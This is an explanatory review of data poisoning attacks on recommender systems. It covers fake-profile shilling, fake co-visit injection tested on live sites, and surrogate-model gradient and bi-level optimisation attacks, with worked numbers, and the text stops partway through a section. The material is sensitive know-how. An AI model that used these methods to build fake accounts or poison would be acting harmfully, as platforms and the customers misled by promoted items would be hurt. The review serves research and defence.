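# Poisoning black-box recommender systems with surrogate models and query feedback

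## How recommenders learn from users and what an outside attacker can see

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items, such as products, films, videos or news stories, to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Most systems work from records of what people clicked, bought or rated. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records, so a seller with an unpopular product can try to change what other customers see by adding false records. Researchers call this data poisoning or, in older literature, shilling. The attacker opens accounts and gives each one an invented history, called a fake profile. The recommender under attack is the victim model, and the item the attacker wants people to see more often (or occasionally less often) is the target item.

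Platforms rarely disclose how their recommenders work, so a realistic attacker has no access to the code, the private logs or the model's parameters (the numbers set during training).

### Learning from other people's behaviour

Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many of these systems, predicts what one person will like from what many others have done. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its two classic forms. A user-based recommender finds people with tastes like yours and suggests what they liked. An item-based recommender finds products similar to the ones you already chose, and two products can count as similar simply because the same people bought both.

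In this example of a small shop, a 1 marks a purchase and a 0 means the shop has no record of one. The last two customers are fake.

| Customer | Tent | Stove | Lantern | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ema | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dev has bought only a tent. A simple item-based recommender counts how many tent buyers also bought each of the other products. Among the real customers, the stove scores 3, the lantern 1 and the teapot 0, so a shop with room for two suggestions offers Dev the stove and the lantern. With the fake rows included, the teapot scores 2 and replaces the lantern, even though no real customer did anything differently.

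Fraudsters on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, use much the same trick. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies how to detect the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which fake clicks tie a poor product to popular ones. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), written partly by employees of Taobao's owner Alibaba, describes it as a common fraud on the site, in which groups of people click the popular products and the poor one together so that the recommender offers the poor one to other customers.

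The shop's table holds implicit feedback, meaning behaviour from which the system infers a preference. Explicit feedback is a direct judgement, such as a star rating. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that a system tracking behaviour passively has little evidence of what people dislike. Dev's 0 for the stove may mean that Dev hates stoves or has never come across one. The attacker is limited too. A fake account on a ratings site can give a rival product one star, but where the system records only clicks, an attacker has to push an item down by pushing others above it.

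Counting shared buyers is only the simplest use of such a table. The models that researchers attack differ in what they do with it:

- Nearest-neighbour models score an item by its similarity to what the user already chose, or by its popularity among similar users.
- Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. WRMF (weighted regularised matrix factorisation), which goes back to Hu and colleagues, fits the ones and zeros of the table but gives the ones more weight. BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking) trains on pairs of items, so that one the user chose scores above one the user did not.
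- NCF (neural collaborative filtering) puts a neural network in place of that fixed multiplication.
- LightGCN, a graph-based model, treats each purchase as a link between a user and an item and blends the numbers of linked users and items over several steps.
- Sequential models predict the next item from the order of earlier ones. NARM uses a recurrent network, which processes a history one item at a time, with an attention mechanism that weights the items. SASRec uses a transformer, the design behind large language models, that looks only backwards along the history. BERT4Rec uses a transformer that looks both ways and trains by filling in hidden items.

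The same fake profile affects each of these models differently. In a nearest-neighbour model, it adds directly to the count of shared buyers. In matrix factorisation, it shifts the numbers that represent the target item, which changes the item's score for every user. Of these models, only the sequential one uses the order of the fake clicks.

### One attack from start to finish

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, simulated a poisoning attack from start to finish on data from Gowalla, a service on which people checked in at places they visited. Their cleaned data covered about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. The attacker wanted five randomly drawn venues to be recommended to as many real users as possible, and had 131 fake accounts, 1% of the number of real users. The attacker could choose the fake check-ins by a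 simple rule (the target venues plus some random ones) or compute them using a surrogate model, a recommender that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim. The researchers then trained the victim model from scratch on the real and fake check-ins together, and counted the real users whose top 50 recommendations now included one of the five venues.

Nobody breaks into anything in this sequence. The platform does the damage itself, when it trains. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write ordinary training as a search for the parameters Θ that make a loss L, the model's error on the data D, as small as possible. Slightly simplified, poisoning changes one term:

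- before the attack: Θ* = arg min L(D)
- after the attack: Θ* = arg min L(D and D_M)

where D_M is the fake data. The platform runs the procedure it always runs and gets different parameters. It follows that a fake profile does nothing to the trained parameters until the platform next trains on it, and nothing at all if a filter removes it first. Experiments usually retrain at once and on everything. An outsider attacking a live site would not know when retraining happens or which accounts survive until then.

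Promoting items is the most common aim in this literature. Wang and colleagues also list demoting particular items and making everyone's recommendations worse, an attack that might come from a rival platform.

Profile pollution is a different attack that often appears in the same papers as poisoning. The attacker adds actions to a real person's history, and the unchanged model then gives that person different recommendations. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, assume that malware on the victim's device adds the items. Tang and colleagues set such attacks aside because they require breaking into other people's accounts. Pollution needs no retraining, but it changes recommendations only for people whose histories the attacker can reach, whereas poisoning can reach every user through the shared model. Results for the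 two attacks also should not be compared directly, since pollution lifted target items far higher than poisoning did when Yue and colleagues tried both on a dataset of film ratings.

### What "black-box" leaves open

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model and its data, a black-box attacker does not, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. These labels are too coarse for recommenders, because an attacker can know one of several things without knowing the others.

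Attackers differ in what they know about a recommender's model type, parameters and training data. An outsider may learn that a site uses a transformer without learning its parameters. Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic to assume access to the training data. Tang and colleagues think it fair to assume the attacker has all or part of it, since product reviews on Amazon, follower lists on Twitter and answers on Quora are public. Yue and colleagues reply that implicit feedback, such as clicks and views, would be very difficult for an outsider to obtain. Their objection seems right for most shops and video sites, since a public review shows that a customer bought a product but not which other products the customer viewed first.

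Bestseller ranks or view counts may reveal an item's popularity even when individual users' histories are hidden, and that is enough for an attacker to choose which popular items to associate with the one being promoted. An attacker can also see some recommendation lists. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) distinguish two common page layouts in *Reverse Attack*. Amazon, Netflix and Yelp show items related to the one on the page, while MovieLens, a film-rating site, bases its suggestions on the visitor's own history. When suggestions are personal, an attacker can read only the lists shown to their own accounts and has to guess at everyone else's.

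Papers differ on what counts as a black-box or grey-box attacker. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* calls an attacker black-box who has the interaction data but knows nothing about the model. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, call the same attacker grey-box. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the algorithm but not its parameters. Another review, *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024), defines black-box access as the ability to supply inputs and read the resulting recommendations, "with or without some auxiliary data". That auxiliary data can be extensive. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, give their attacker real users' histories from a second platform.

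The table sets out six of these attackers. None of them knows the victim's parameters.

| Work | Its label | Type of model | Interaction data | Recommendation lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | grey-box | unknown | known | not used |
| *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) | black-box | unknown | known | not used |
| Mao and colleagues | black-box | unknown | partly known | not used |
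| Fan and colleagues | black-box | unknown | from another platform | visible for the attacker's own accounts |
| Yue and colleagues | black-box | known in the main tests | unknown, popularity included | top 100 visible |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Reverse Attack* | black-box | unknown, except that it is collaborative filtering | unknown | visible as to any ordinary user |

The black-box attackers in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* and *Reverse Attack* have no information in common. The attacker in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* has the data but never looks at the recommendation lists, while the attacker in *Reverse Attack* has only what the site displays, so the success of one attack is not evidence about the other.

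A paper's stated assumptions about what the attacker knows still need checking against its method. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker without the victim's parameters or training data, yet its pollution attack chooses items partly from historical logs of what people view or buy together. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) improves on the three labels by separating research on limited knowledge of the dataset from research on limited knowledge of the model.

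### Budgets and measures

The fake-user budget is the number of fake accounts the attacker may use, usually given as a percentage of real users. Many experiments allow 1%, which is 131 accounts on Gowalla. Mao and colleagues note that 1% would be 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, and they test budgets as low as 0.05%, which would be 500 accounts on that platform. They also caution that a small budget does not by itself make an attack hard to detect. Researchers usually cap the length of each fake profile as well, since one account with thousands of clicks could otherwise have as much effect as many smaller ones.

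The usual measure of success is the hit ratio at K:

HR@K = (real users whose top K recommendations include the target item) ÷ (all real users evaluated)

Suppose a site has 1,000 real users and the attacker opens 10 accounts, a 1% budget. The model puts the target item in the top ten for 20 users when trained on clean data, so HR@10 is 2%. When trained on the poisoned data, it does so for 50 users, and HR@10 is 5%. The lift, meaning exposure after the attack minus exposure on the same model without it, is 3 percentage points. Suppose a different model showed the item to 80 users before the attack and 100 after it. Its final HR@10 is 10%, twice as high as the first model's, but its lift is only 2 points. Comparing the two models by final HR@10 alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the second is more vulnerable.

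Ratios can mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating an attack's effect. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), an attack with a 1% budget on a video dataset raised the hit ratio 33-fold when the attacker knew the victim model and 4,000-fold when the victim was a different type of model. The larger increase probably reflects a lower starting point rather than a more effective attack. A hit ratio cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise 4,000-fold only if it starts at 0.025% or less, and even a small final hit ratio would be a large multiple of that.

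HR@K gives equal credit to every rank in the top K, while NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit to higher ranks. With a single target item, a user contributes 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) if the item is in the top K, and nothing otherwise. First place contributes 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29. If the item ranked first for all 50 people in the example, NDCG@10 averaged over the 1,000 users would be 0.05, compared with about 0.014 if it ranked tenth for all of them. The hit ratio would be the same in both cases.

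Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Tang and colleagues count a hit when any one of five target items makes the top 50. Yue and colleagues, to save computation, rank each test item against only 100 randomly drawn others. An item ranked at random would land in the top ten of those 101 about 10% of the time, but less than 0.1% of the time in the full catalogue of 13,046 games in one of their datasets.

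### Transfer and visible lists

For an attacker who cannot see inside the victim model, much depends on transfer, meaning whether fake profiles designed on one model also work on another. Xie and colleagues added fake profiles that an existing method had computed on WRMF to film data, then trained several models on the poisoned data. HR@10 for the target items rose by 32% over its clean level on WRMF, but by only 16% on BPR and 22% on LightGCN. The poison therefore transferred with less effect, in a test where the attacker had the real training data. It is harder to say whether it still transfers when the attacker has only partial data or the two models differ more.

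The other open question is how much the visible recommendation lists help an attacker. They are an outsider's only direct evidence of how the victim behaves, and an attacker can use them to check whether fake profiles are working or to build a surrogate that imitates the victim. But each list shows only the order of the first few items, without their scores, and the attacker must make a query (a request for recommendations) to get it. One could measure the lists' value by comparing an attacker who uses them with one who has the same data and the same number of fake accounts but doesn't use the lists.

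## Fake profiles built by rule and from public recommendation lists, 2004–2017

In the first poisoning attacks on recommenders, the attacker filled in fake profiles by a fixed rule, without a surrogate model. In one early version, the attacker copied whole profiles from the site's own database and added a top rating for the target item. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, call this the least practical of the early attacks because it requires so much knowledge. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how well an attack could work with public averages instead.

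### Random and average attacks

Lam and Riedl's research group ran MovieLens, and the two tried their attacks on a dataset from the site, with about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts. Each account rated every film, and gave the maximum of 5 to 22 target films. The other ratings depended on the attack:

- In the random attack, they follow a bell curve around 3.6, the average of all ratings on the site. An outsider could estimate that figure from a sample of users.
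- In the average attack, they follow a bell curve around each film's own average. MovieLens displayed these averages, and the Internet Movie Database published its own.

Both attacks suit a user-based recommender, which predicts a rating like this:

predicted rating = the user's own average + the weighted average of (neighbour's rating of the film − neighbour's own average)

The neighbours here are up to 20 users who have rated the film and whose ratings correlate best with the user's. A fake profile that averages 3.6 and gives the target film 5 rates it 1.4 above the profile's average. If all 20 neighbours are fake profiles like this, a real user who also averages 3.6 gets a predicted rating of 5. Few real users have rated an obscure film, so fake profiles can more easily fill the 20 places, and Lam and Riedl found that unpopular films were easier to push on this recommender. Enlarging the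 neighbourhood to 500 users made the attack slightly easier.

To become neighbours, the fake accounts have to resemble real users. People broadly agree about which films are good, so a profile that follows each film's average rating should correlate a little with almost everyone. A profile of random ratings correlates with a given user only by chance, but among 100 such profiles some will probably pass the recommender's minimum correlation of 0.1. The accounts rated every film because the recommender discounted correlations between users who had rated few of the same films.

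The table shows how many of the 22 target films appeared in the average user's top 40 when Lam and Riedl added 100 fake accounts. The figures after the attacks are calculated from the percentage increases they report.

| | User-based recommender | Item-based recommender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random attack | about 10 | about 0.8 |
| Average attack | about 11.5 | about 0.5 |

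Even 25 fake accounts, about 0.3% of the number of real users, brought the user-based figure to about 8 with the average attack. But the number of fake accounts understates the size of the attack, because a hundred accounts that each rate 3,404 films add about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had supplied. Lam and Riedl concede that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings.

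It was much harder to promote films on the item-based recommender, which predicts a rating by averaging the user's own ratings of similar films. The attacker's rating of 5 never enters that average and can only change which films count as similar. When 100 accounts used the random attack to suppress the target films by giving them the lowest rating, the item-based recommender showed those films more than three times as often, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why.

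### Bandwagon and probe attacks

The average attack still needs the average rating of every film. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), Burke, Mobasher and colleagues described the bandwagon attack, which needs only a list of bestsellers. The attacker fills each fake profile with widely known, popular products and gives the target item a top rating. A user-based recommender can compare two users only on items that both have rated, and most people have rated the bestsellers, so the fake profile overlaps with nearly everyone's.

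Fake profiles can give some bestsellers low ratings. Burke and colleagues give an example in which the fake accounts rate popular books high in some profiles and low in others, to match readers with different tastes. They doubt that an earlier version with only two popular items would work in practice, because real recommenders ignore users with so few rated items in common. Mobasher and colleagues describe a version that gives every bestseller the top rating and adds random ratings for other items. It still worked on user-based recommenders when the profiles covered only a small part of the catalogue.

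On item-based recommenders, though, they found that the bandwagon attack did not work well. One possible reason is how these recommenders compare two items. For each user who rated both, the recommender multiplies the two ratings' differences from that user's average, then adds up the products and scales the total. In a long bandwagon profile that averages about 3.6, the bestseller and the target are each 1.4 above the average, so the profile adds about 2 to the sum. If the attacker instead gives everything else the lowest rating, 1, the average falls close to 1, both items are nearly 4 above it, and the profile adds almost 16.

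Mobasher and colleagues use these low ratings in their segmented attack, which gives top ratings to the target and to items that one group of customers likes. In their example, a children's fantasy author would pair their book with Harry Potter and ignore readers of gardening books. They report that the attack worked well against an item-based recommender. It also needs no site statistics, only some idea of what the group likes. The attacker doesn't need the low ratings if the recommender just counts shared buyers, like the camping shop's earlier.

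An attacker who doesn't know which items to put in a fake profile can also take them from the recommender's own suggestions. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) found in *Recommender Systems* that attacks could succeed with little knowledge of a site's statistics. Researchers associate them with the probe attack, in which the attacker gives an account a few starting ratings and then fills out the profile with the items the site recommends. On a user-based recommender, those items come from the ratings of similar users, so the profile is likely to overlap with a real group of neighbours.

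This is an early use of query feedback. The attacker uses the returned lists to choose items, but not to measure whether the target item is rising. Burke and colleagues use a similar name, "probing attack", for a different method, in which the attacker runs a series of small attacks and tests to try to discover which algorithm a site runs and how its operators have configured it. They left open whether each probe would reveal enough to justify making it.

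### Fake co-visits

Many sites list items that visitors to the current page also viewed. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) argue that attacks designed for a table of ratings don't apply to these lists, which need no ratings. They designed an attack for such lists and tested it on live websites.

They picture the site's data as a graph. Each item is a point with a number, its view count. A line between two items carries the number of co-visits, meaning the times that visitors viewed both. To fill the list on an item's page, the site ranks the other items by similarity and leaves out those with too few views. Similarity is the number of co-visits divided by a correction for popularity. For YouTube, Yang and colleagues take the correction to be the product of the two view counts:

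similarity(i, j) = co-visits(i, j) ÷ (views(i) × views(j))

The attacker wants to raise the target item's user impression, the probability that a random visitor sees it. The attacker picks some pages, called anchor items, and adds fake co-visits between each anchor and the target until the target enters the anchor's recommendation list. In an example with five items, ten fake co-visits with each of two anchors put the target on both lists, in place of the item that was there before. To demote a target, the attacker raises other items until they displace it.

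With a limited number of fake co-visits, the attacker has to decide which anchors to attack and how many to spend on each. Yang and colleagues express this as a constrained linear optimisation problem, in which the attacker maximises a total subject to limits. In outline:

- maximise: the share of visitors who see a page that lists the target
- subject to: the fake co-visits on all anchors together stay within the budget

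A popular anchor offers more visitors, but its list may be harder to enter. The YouTube formula gives the price of entry. The anchor's own view count divides the score of every item on its list, so it cancels out, and the target gets in when

(c + m) ÷ (v + M) > s

Here c is the number of real co-visits between the target and the anchor, m is the number of fake ones, v is the target's real view count, and M is the total number of fake co-visits across all anchors. The last item on the list has the same ratio, co-visits with the anchor divided by views, equal to s. For a fixed M, the condition gives a minimum for m.

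Suppose the last item on a list has 200 views and 20 co-visits with the anchor, so s is 0.1. A target with 50 views and no co-visits needs six fake co-visits to get onto the list, since 6 ÷ 56 is just above 0.1. If the attacker also makes 60 fake co-visits between the target and other anchors, the target's view count rises and it needs 13 to get onto the same list. An attacker who chose each anchor separately would therefore underestimate how many fake co-visits are needed. The target also has to reach the site's minimum view count, however high its similarity.

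### Inferring the graph and testing on live sites

Yang and colleagues consider an insider, who could read the graph directly, and two kinds of outsider. On YouTube, an outsider sees the recommendation lists and view counts but not the co-visits. On Amazon or eBay, an outsider sees only the lists and has to estimate the view counts first, then the co-visits.

To estimate co-visits, the attacker adds an item of their own to the site as a probe. They insert fake co-visits between the probe and an existing item until the probe appears on that item's list. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the probe appears after six fake co-visits, so the attacker infers that the items already on the list have at least six each. The method gives lower bounds rather than exact counts. That may matter little for promotion, because the attacker mostly needs to know how many co-visits it takes to enter the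 list, and the probe tests this directly. Using the list to infer the site's hidden data goes further than using it to choose items for a fake profile.

Yang and colleagues first tested the attack on synthetic graphs, varying the attacker's knowledge, the graph's structure and the number of fake co-visits. They then ran it on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. In each round they chose anchors, inserted fake co-visits and examined the resulting recommendation lists. Each round took 48 to 72 hours, so the testing period of about 21 days allowed roughly seven to ten rounds. They report that the attack was feasible and effective on real services.

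These trials are stronger evidence than a simulation in that the researchers did not build the system under attack or control how it updated. They are weaker evidence of the attack's effect, though, because nobody can rerun three weeks of YouTube without the fake visits, whereas Lam and Riedl could compare the same recommender with and without the fake accounts. Real visitors also change the lists during a trial, which makes it harder to attribute a change in a target's position entirely to the attack.

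Yang and colleagues propose several defences, including making the public numbers less precise. A site could show a video with 3,827 views as having "3500+" or "2000+", which would make the attacker's estimates less accurate. The lists would still be visible, however, so an attacker could watch for the moment a probe appears. They also suggest counting co-visits only from registered users, using CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), and detecting the fake co-visits themselves.

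### What these attacks could not calculate

An attacker using the random, average or bandwagon attack does not calculate how a fake rating will change the target's exposure. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* describes such attacks as agnostic to the recommendation algorithm. They need little computation, and later researchers kept using them as baselines, but the attacker cannot tell a good profile from a bad one before submitting it. For example, in Lam and Riedl's item-based results, 25 average-attack accounts raised the target films' presence in the top 40 by 158%, while 100 accounts raised it by only 117%.

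The probe attack picks more suitable items but has the same gap, because a recommended item may not be the one that would help the target most.

Yang and colleagues did optimise the target's exposure. They could do this because a co-visit changes a few known counts, which the formula turns into a ranking. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* accordingly classes their method as an attack on association-rule recommenders, which link items that often occur together. The attack also deals only with lists attached to items, and cannot predict a list that depends on the visitor's own history.

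Matrix factorisation has no such formula, because the effect of a fake click on a person's recommendations is known only after the model has been trained. To choose the best fake profiles, an attacker has to solve two nested optimisation problems, where the outer problem is choosing the clicks and the inner one is training the model. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation, and it requires a model that the attacker can train.

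## Computing fake profiles on a surrogate recommender, 2016–2020

An attacker cannot find the best fake profile by trying them all on the surrogate model, because a profile of 20 items from a catalogue of 25,000 can take more than 10⁶⁹ forms. Researchers used the gradient instead. For each entry in the fake profiles, it gives the rate at which the attacker's result would change if that entry rose slightly. The attacker moves every entry a little in the direction that helps, retrains the model and computes the gradient again.

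### Attacks on a known model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, computed fake ratings to attack matrix factorisation. Their white-box attacker knows the victim's ratings, training algorithm and settings. They defend this assumption as a worst case and add that an insider could leak such details. The attacker can try to move the predicted ratings of chosen items (an integrity attack), make predictions worse in general (an availability attack), or combine the two. One combination promotes an item while changing other predictions as little as possible, which makes the attack harder for the operator to notice.

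To get the gradient, the attacker has to know how a fake rating changes the trained model. Once training has finished, each item's list of numbers satisfies an equation that balances the errors on all its ratings. Li and colleagues differentiate that equation, which gives

change in the item's numbers per point of fake rating = (λI + Σ u uᵀ)⁻¹ f

f is the fake user's list of numbers, and the sum runs over the lists u of everyone who rated the item. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Each extra rater enlarges the sum, so a fake rating moves an obscure item further than a popular one. Lam and Riedl had found the same pattern in experiments on a user-based recommender.

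Li and colleagues built two attacks on this gradient. In projected gradient ascent (PGA), each fake account gets a random set of items, and the attacker adjusts only the ratings, clipping any that fall outside the permitted scale. Real users tend to rate popular films, so accounts with randomly chosen films may stand out. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) therefore starts with ratings near each item's average. Each step moves the ratings along the gradient, pulls them back towards the average and adds random noise. At the end, each account keeps only the items with its most extreme ratings.

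On MovieLens data, PGA reduced prediction accuracy the most. But a t-test, which checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain, showed a significant difference between the films its fake accounts rated and those real users rated. SGLD reduced accuracy slightly less, and the test showed no significant difference (p above 0.7). This is weak evidence that an operator would miss the accounts, because Li and colleagues had used the same test to tune the attack.

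Working out derivatives by hand for every new model is laborious. In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) instead estimated the gradient from trials. Their attack starts with 64 profiles from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates examples and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The attacker changes the profiles slightly in several directions, briefly retrains the recommender after each change, and uses the results to estimate how to adjust them. The attacker must know the form of the model and the loss it minimises, as Christakopoulou and Banerjee state explicitly in their slides for the 2019 conference version, *Adversarial Attacks on an oblivious recommender*.

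Most of their tests tried to push films down. Removing a user's top-ranked film from that user's top ten worked for 53 of the 55 users they sampled. They also tried to lower a film's average predicted score by at least one point among everyone who had not rated it, but this worked for only 6 of 29 films.

### Aiming at the list instead of the score

A better predicted rating does not always bring more exposure. If an attack raises the target item's predicted rating from two stars to three for every user, but every user already has ten items predicted above four, the target still does not appear in anyone's top ten. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) therefore optimised the target's place in users' recommendation lists.

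The attacker cannot optimize the hit ratio directly because it changes only in jumps, when the target item enters a user's top ten, and so has no useful gradient. The attacker instead uses a smooth substitute that compares the target's score with the score of each item in a user's top ten. Each comparison gives a value near 1 when the other item is well ahead and near 0 when the target is well ahead, and the attacker minimizes the total.

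Fang and colleagues build the fake accounts one at a time and concentrate on 400 influential users, those whose ratings most affect the predictions for the target item. They compute which items each account rates but assign the final ratings as in the earlier average attack. PGA instead computes the ratings and picks the items at random.

The table gives HR@10 on a Yelp dataset with 11,534 real users and about 58 fake ones (0.5%). Each fake user rated the target item and 20 others. Together they added about 1,200 ratings to the dataset's half a million, a far smaller share than in Lam and Riedl's attacks.

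| Attack | HR@10 | HR@10 after the operator filters accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| PGA | 16.2% | 0.6% |
| SGLD | 17.6% | 2.8% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 random users | 16.5% | 2.7% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| Fang and colleagues, all users | 23.0% | 4.3% |

Optimising the attack for influential users worked about as well as optimising it for all users, but optimising it for 400 random users removed its advantage over Li and colleagues' attacks.

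The last column shows the exposure that remained after a classifier removed the accounts it labelled fake. Fang and colleagues conclude that their attack is still effective, but it lost about four-fifths of its exposure at this budget, compared with about a quarter at a 3% budget. They had trained the classifier on 800 examples of the same attack, which a real operator might not have.

In these tests the attacker knew everything about the victim. The attack also worked when the attacker had only some of the ratings and assumed the wrong number of latent factors for each user and item, but the attacker still knew that the victim used matrix factorisation.

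### The bi-level problem

Tang and colleagues removed that last piece of knowledge. Their attacker computes the fake profiles on a surrogate and submits them to a victim that may be a different kind of model. They write the bi-level problem as follows, where D and D_M are again the real and fake data but Θ now stands for the surrogate's parameters:

- outer problem: choose D_M to minimise L_adv(Θ*)
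- inner problem: Θ* = arg min L(D and D_M)

The inner problem simulates the platform's retraining. The outer problem minimizes the attacker's loss L_adv, which falls as the target item's scores for real users rise relative to other items' scores. Every change to the fake data changes the solution to the inner problem.

Tang and colleagues therefore solve the two problems with a loop:

1. Fill the fake profiles with some starting clicks.
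2. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data for a fixed number of steps.
3. Compute L_adv for the real users, and its gradient with respect to every entry in the fake profiles.
4. Move each entry a little in the direction that lowers L_adv.
5. Turn the entries back into valid clicks and return to step 2.

The fifth step, projection, converts the values from step 4, such as 0.3, back to the ones and zeros that the table can hold. Tang and colleagues turn any entry above 0.2 into a click and set the rest to 0. An entry at 0 therefore has to rise by more than 0.2 in one step to become a click, while an existing click stays unless it falls by about 0.8. This makes clicks easier to add than to remove.

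### The part of the gradient that runs through training

Step 3 is the difficult one, because a fake click can affect L_adv in two ways:

total gradient = ∂L_adv/∂D_M + (∂L_adv/∂Θ*) × (dΘ*/dD_M)

The first term is the direct effect of a fake click on the scores, with the trained parameters held fixed. The second is the effect through training, in which the click changes the parameters, which change the scores. The first term is zero in WRMF, the matrix factorisation model that Tang and colleagues use as a surrogate, because a real user's score for an item depends only on the parameters learned for that user and that item. The fake data can affect the score only by changing those parameters.

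A model with a single number for each user and item makes this concrete. Let a real user's number be p and the target's number be q, so that the user's predicted score is p × q. A fake user has the number f and a fake entry x for the target. The model predicts f × q for that entry, and one training step of size a on the squared error (x − fq)² changes q by

2af(x − fq)

If p = 1, f = 0.5, a = 0.1 and q starts at 0.2, the step lowers q to 0.19 when x = 0 and raises it to 0.29 when x = 1. The real user's score rises by 0.1 for each unit of x, so the total derivative is 0.1. The partial derivative is zero because x does not appear in p × q. An attacker who computed only the partial derivative would conclude that the fake click had no effect and would have no reason to change it.

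The three attacks above all account to some degree for how the trained parameters depend on the fake data, although Tang and colleagues argue that earlier work completely ignored this dependence. Li and colleagues differentiate the trained item numbers with respect to a fake rating, and Fang and colleagues use nearly the same formula. Christakopoulou and Banerjee capture the dependence by retraining, which takes several extra training runs for every step.

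Li et al. and Fang et al. hold the real users' latent factors fixed when they differentiate. In actual training, changing one item's factors alters those of the users who rated it, then those of the other items they rated, and so on. Both formulas also assume that training reaches an exact optimum, but a platform that stops after a set number of steps may never reach one.

### Unrolling the training steps

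Tang and colleagues compute the whole second term by unrolling the training. Each training step is a formula that computes new parameters from the previous ones and the data. The attacker records every step, then works backwards from the target's final score to the fake entries using backpropagation, the method also used to train neural networks.

In the one-number model, with p and f fixed, each training step multiplies the derivative by 0.95 and adds 0.1. After 100 steps the derivative is 1.99. Li and colleagues' formula, without the penalty, gives 2, the value the derivative approaches as training continues. The two methods agree here because the example contains nothing that the formula omits, but they can differ in a full model.

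Recording the surrogate model's parameters at every training step takes memory proportional to the number of steps times the number of parameters. For a site with a million users and a million items, a model that uses 64 numbers for each user and each item would have 128 million parameters. Storing a copy of them for each of 100 steps would take about 51 gigabytes at four bytes per number, not counting intermediate results.

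An attacker can save memory by unrolling only the last few training steps and treating everything before them as fixed. In the one-number model, unrolling only the last 5 of the 100 steps gives a derivative of 0.45, less than a quarter of the full value. With only one fake entry, this error hardly matters because the attacker could compensate with a larger step size. With thousands of entries, the shortcut may shrink some parts of the gradient more than others, leading the attacker to change the wrong clicks.

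Tang and colleagues measured how much this shortcut weakened the attack, using synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. They used WRMF as the surrogate, trained it for 100 steps in each round, and updated the fake data 50 times. With every training step unrolled, HR@10 reached 0.568, so more than half the real users had the target in their top ten. With only 5% of the steps unrolled, the attacker stored one-twentieth as many steps, and HR@10 reached 0.368, about two-thirds as high.

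The comparison is good evidence that the missing part of the gradient matters, because only the amount of unrolling changed. The hit ratios are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a real site. The attack added fake users equal to 11% of the number of real users, rather than the usual 1%, and with only 300 items, even a random ranking would put the target in 3.3% of top-ten lists.

In other areas of machine learning, working back through only a few steps has often hurt results less. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, tested this shortcut on choosing training settings and on meta-learning (training models to learn new tasks quickly). It often performed about as well as the exact gradient, with far less memory and half the computing time.

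The difference may depend on how quickly the influence of early training steps fades. If the one-number model kept only 50% of the earlier contributions at each step, instead of 95%, the last five steps would supply 97% of the derivative. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) gives an error bound that grows exponentially as the attacker keeps fewer steps. The bound assumes that the inner problem has a single, well-defined minimum, which matrix factorisation lacks. The paper also proposes an estimate that needs less memory and is correct on average, so memory may limit future attackers less than it did in 2020.

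### A surrogate with a direct effect

An attacker can also choose a surrogate in which the direct effect is not zero, such as ItemAE, an item autoencoder that Tang and colleagues suggest. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. ItemAE takes one item's column from the purchase table, with one entry per user, and uses the rebuilt entries as predicted scores.

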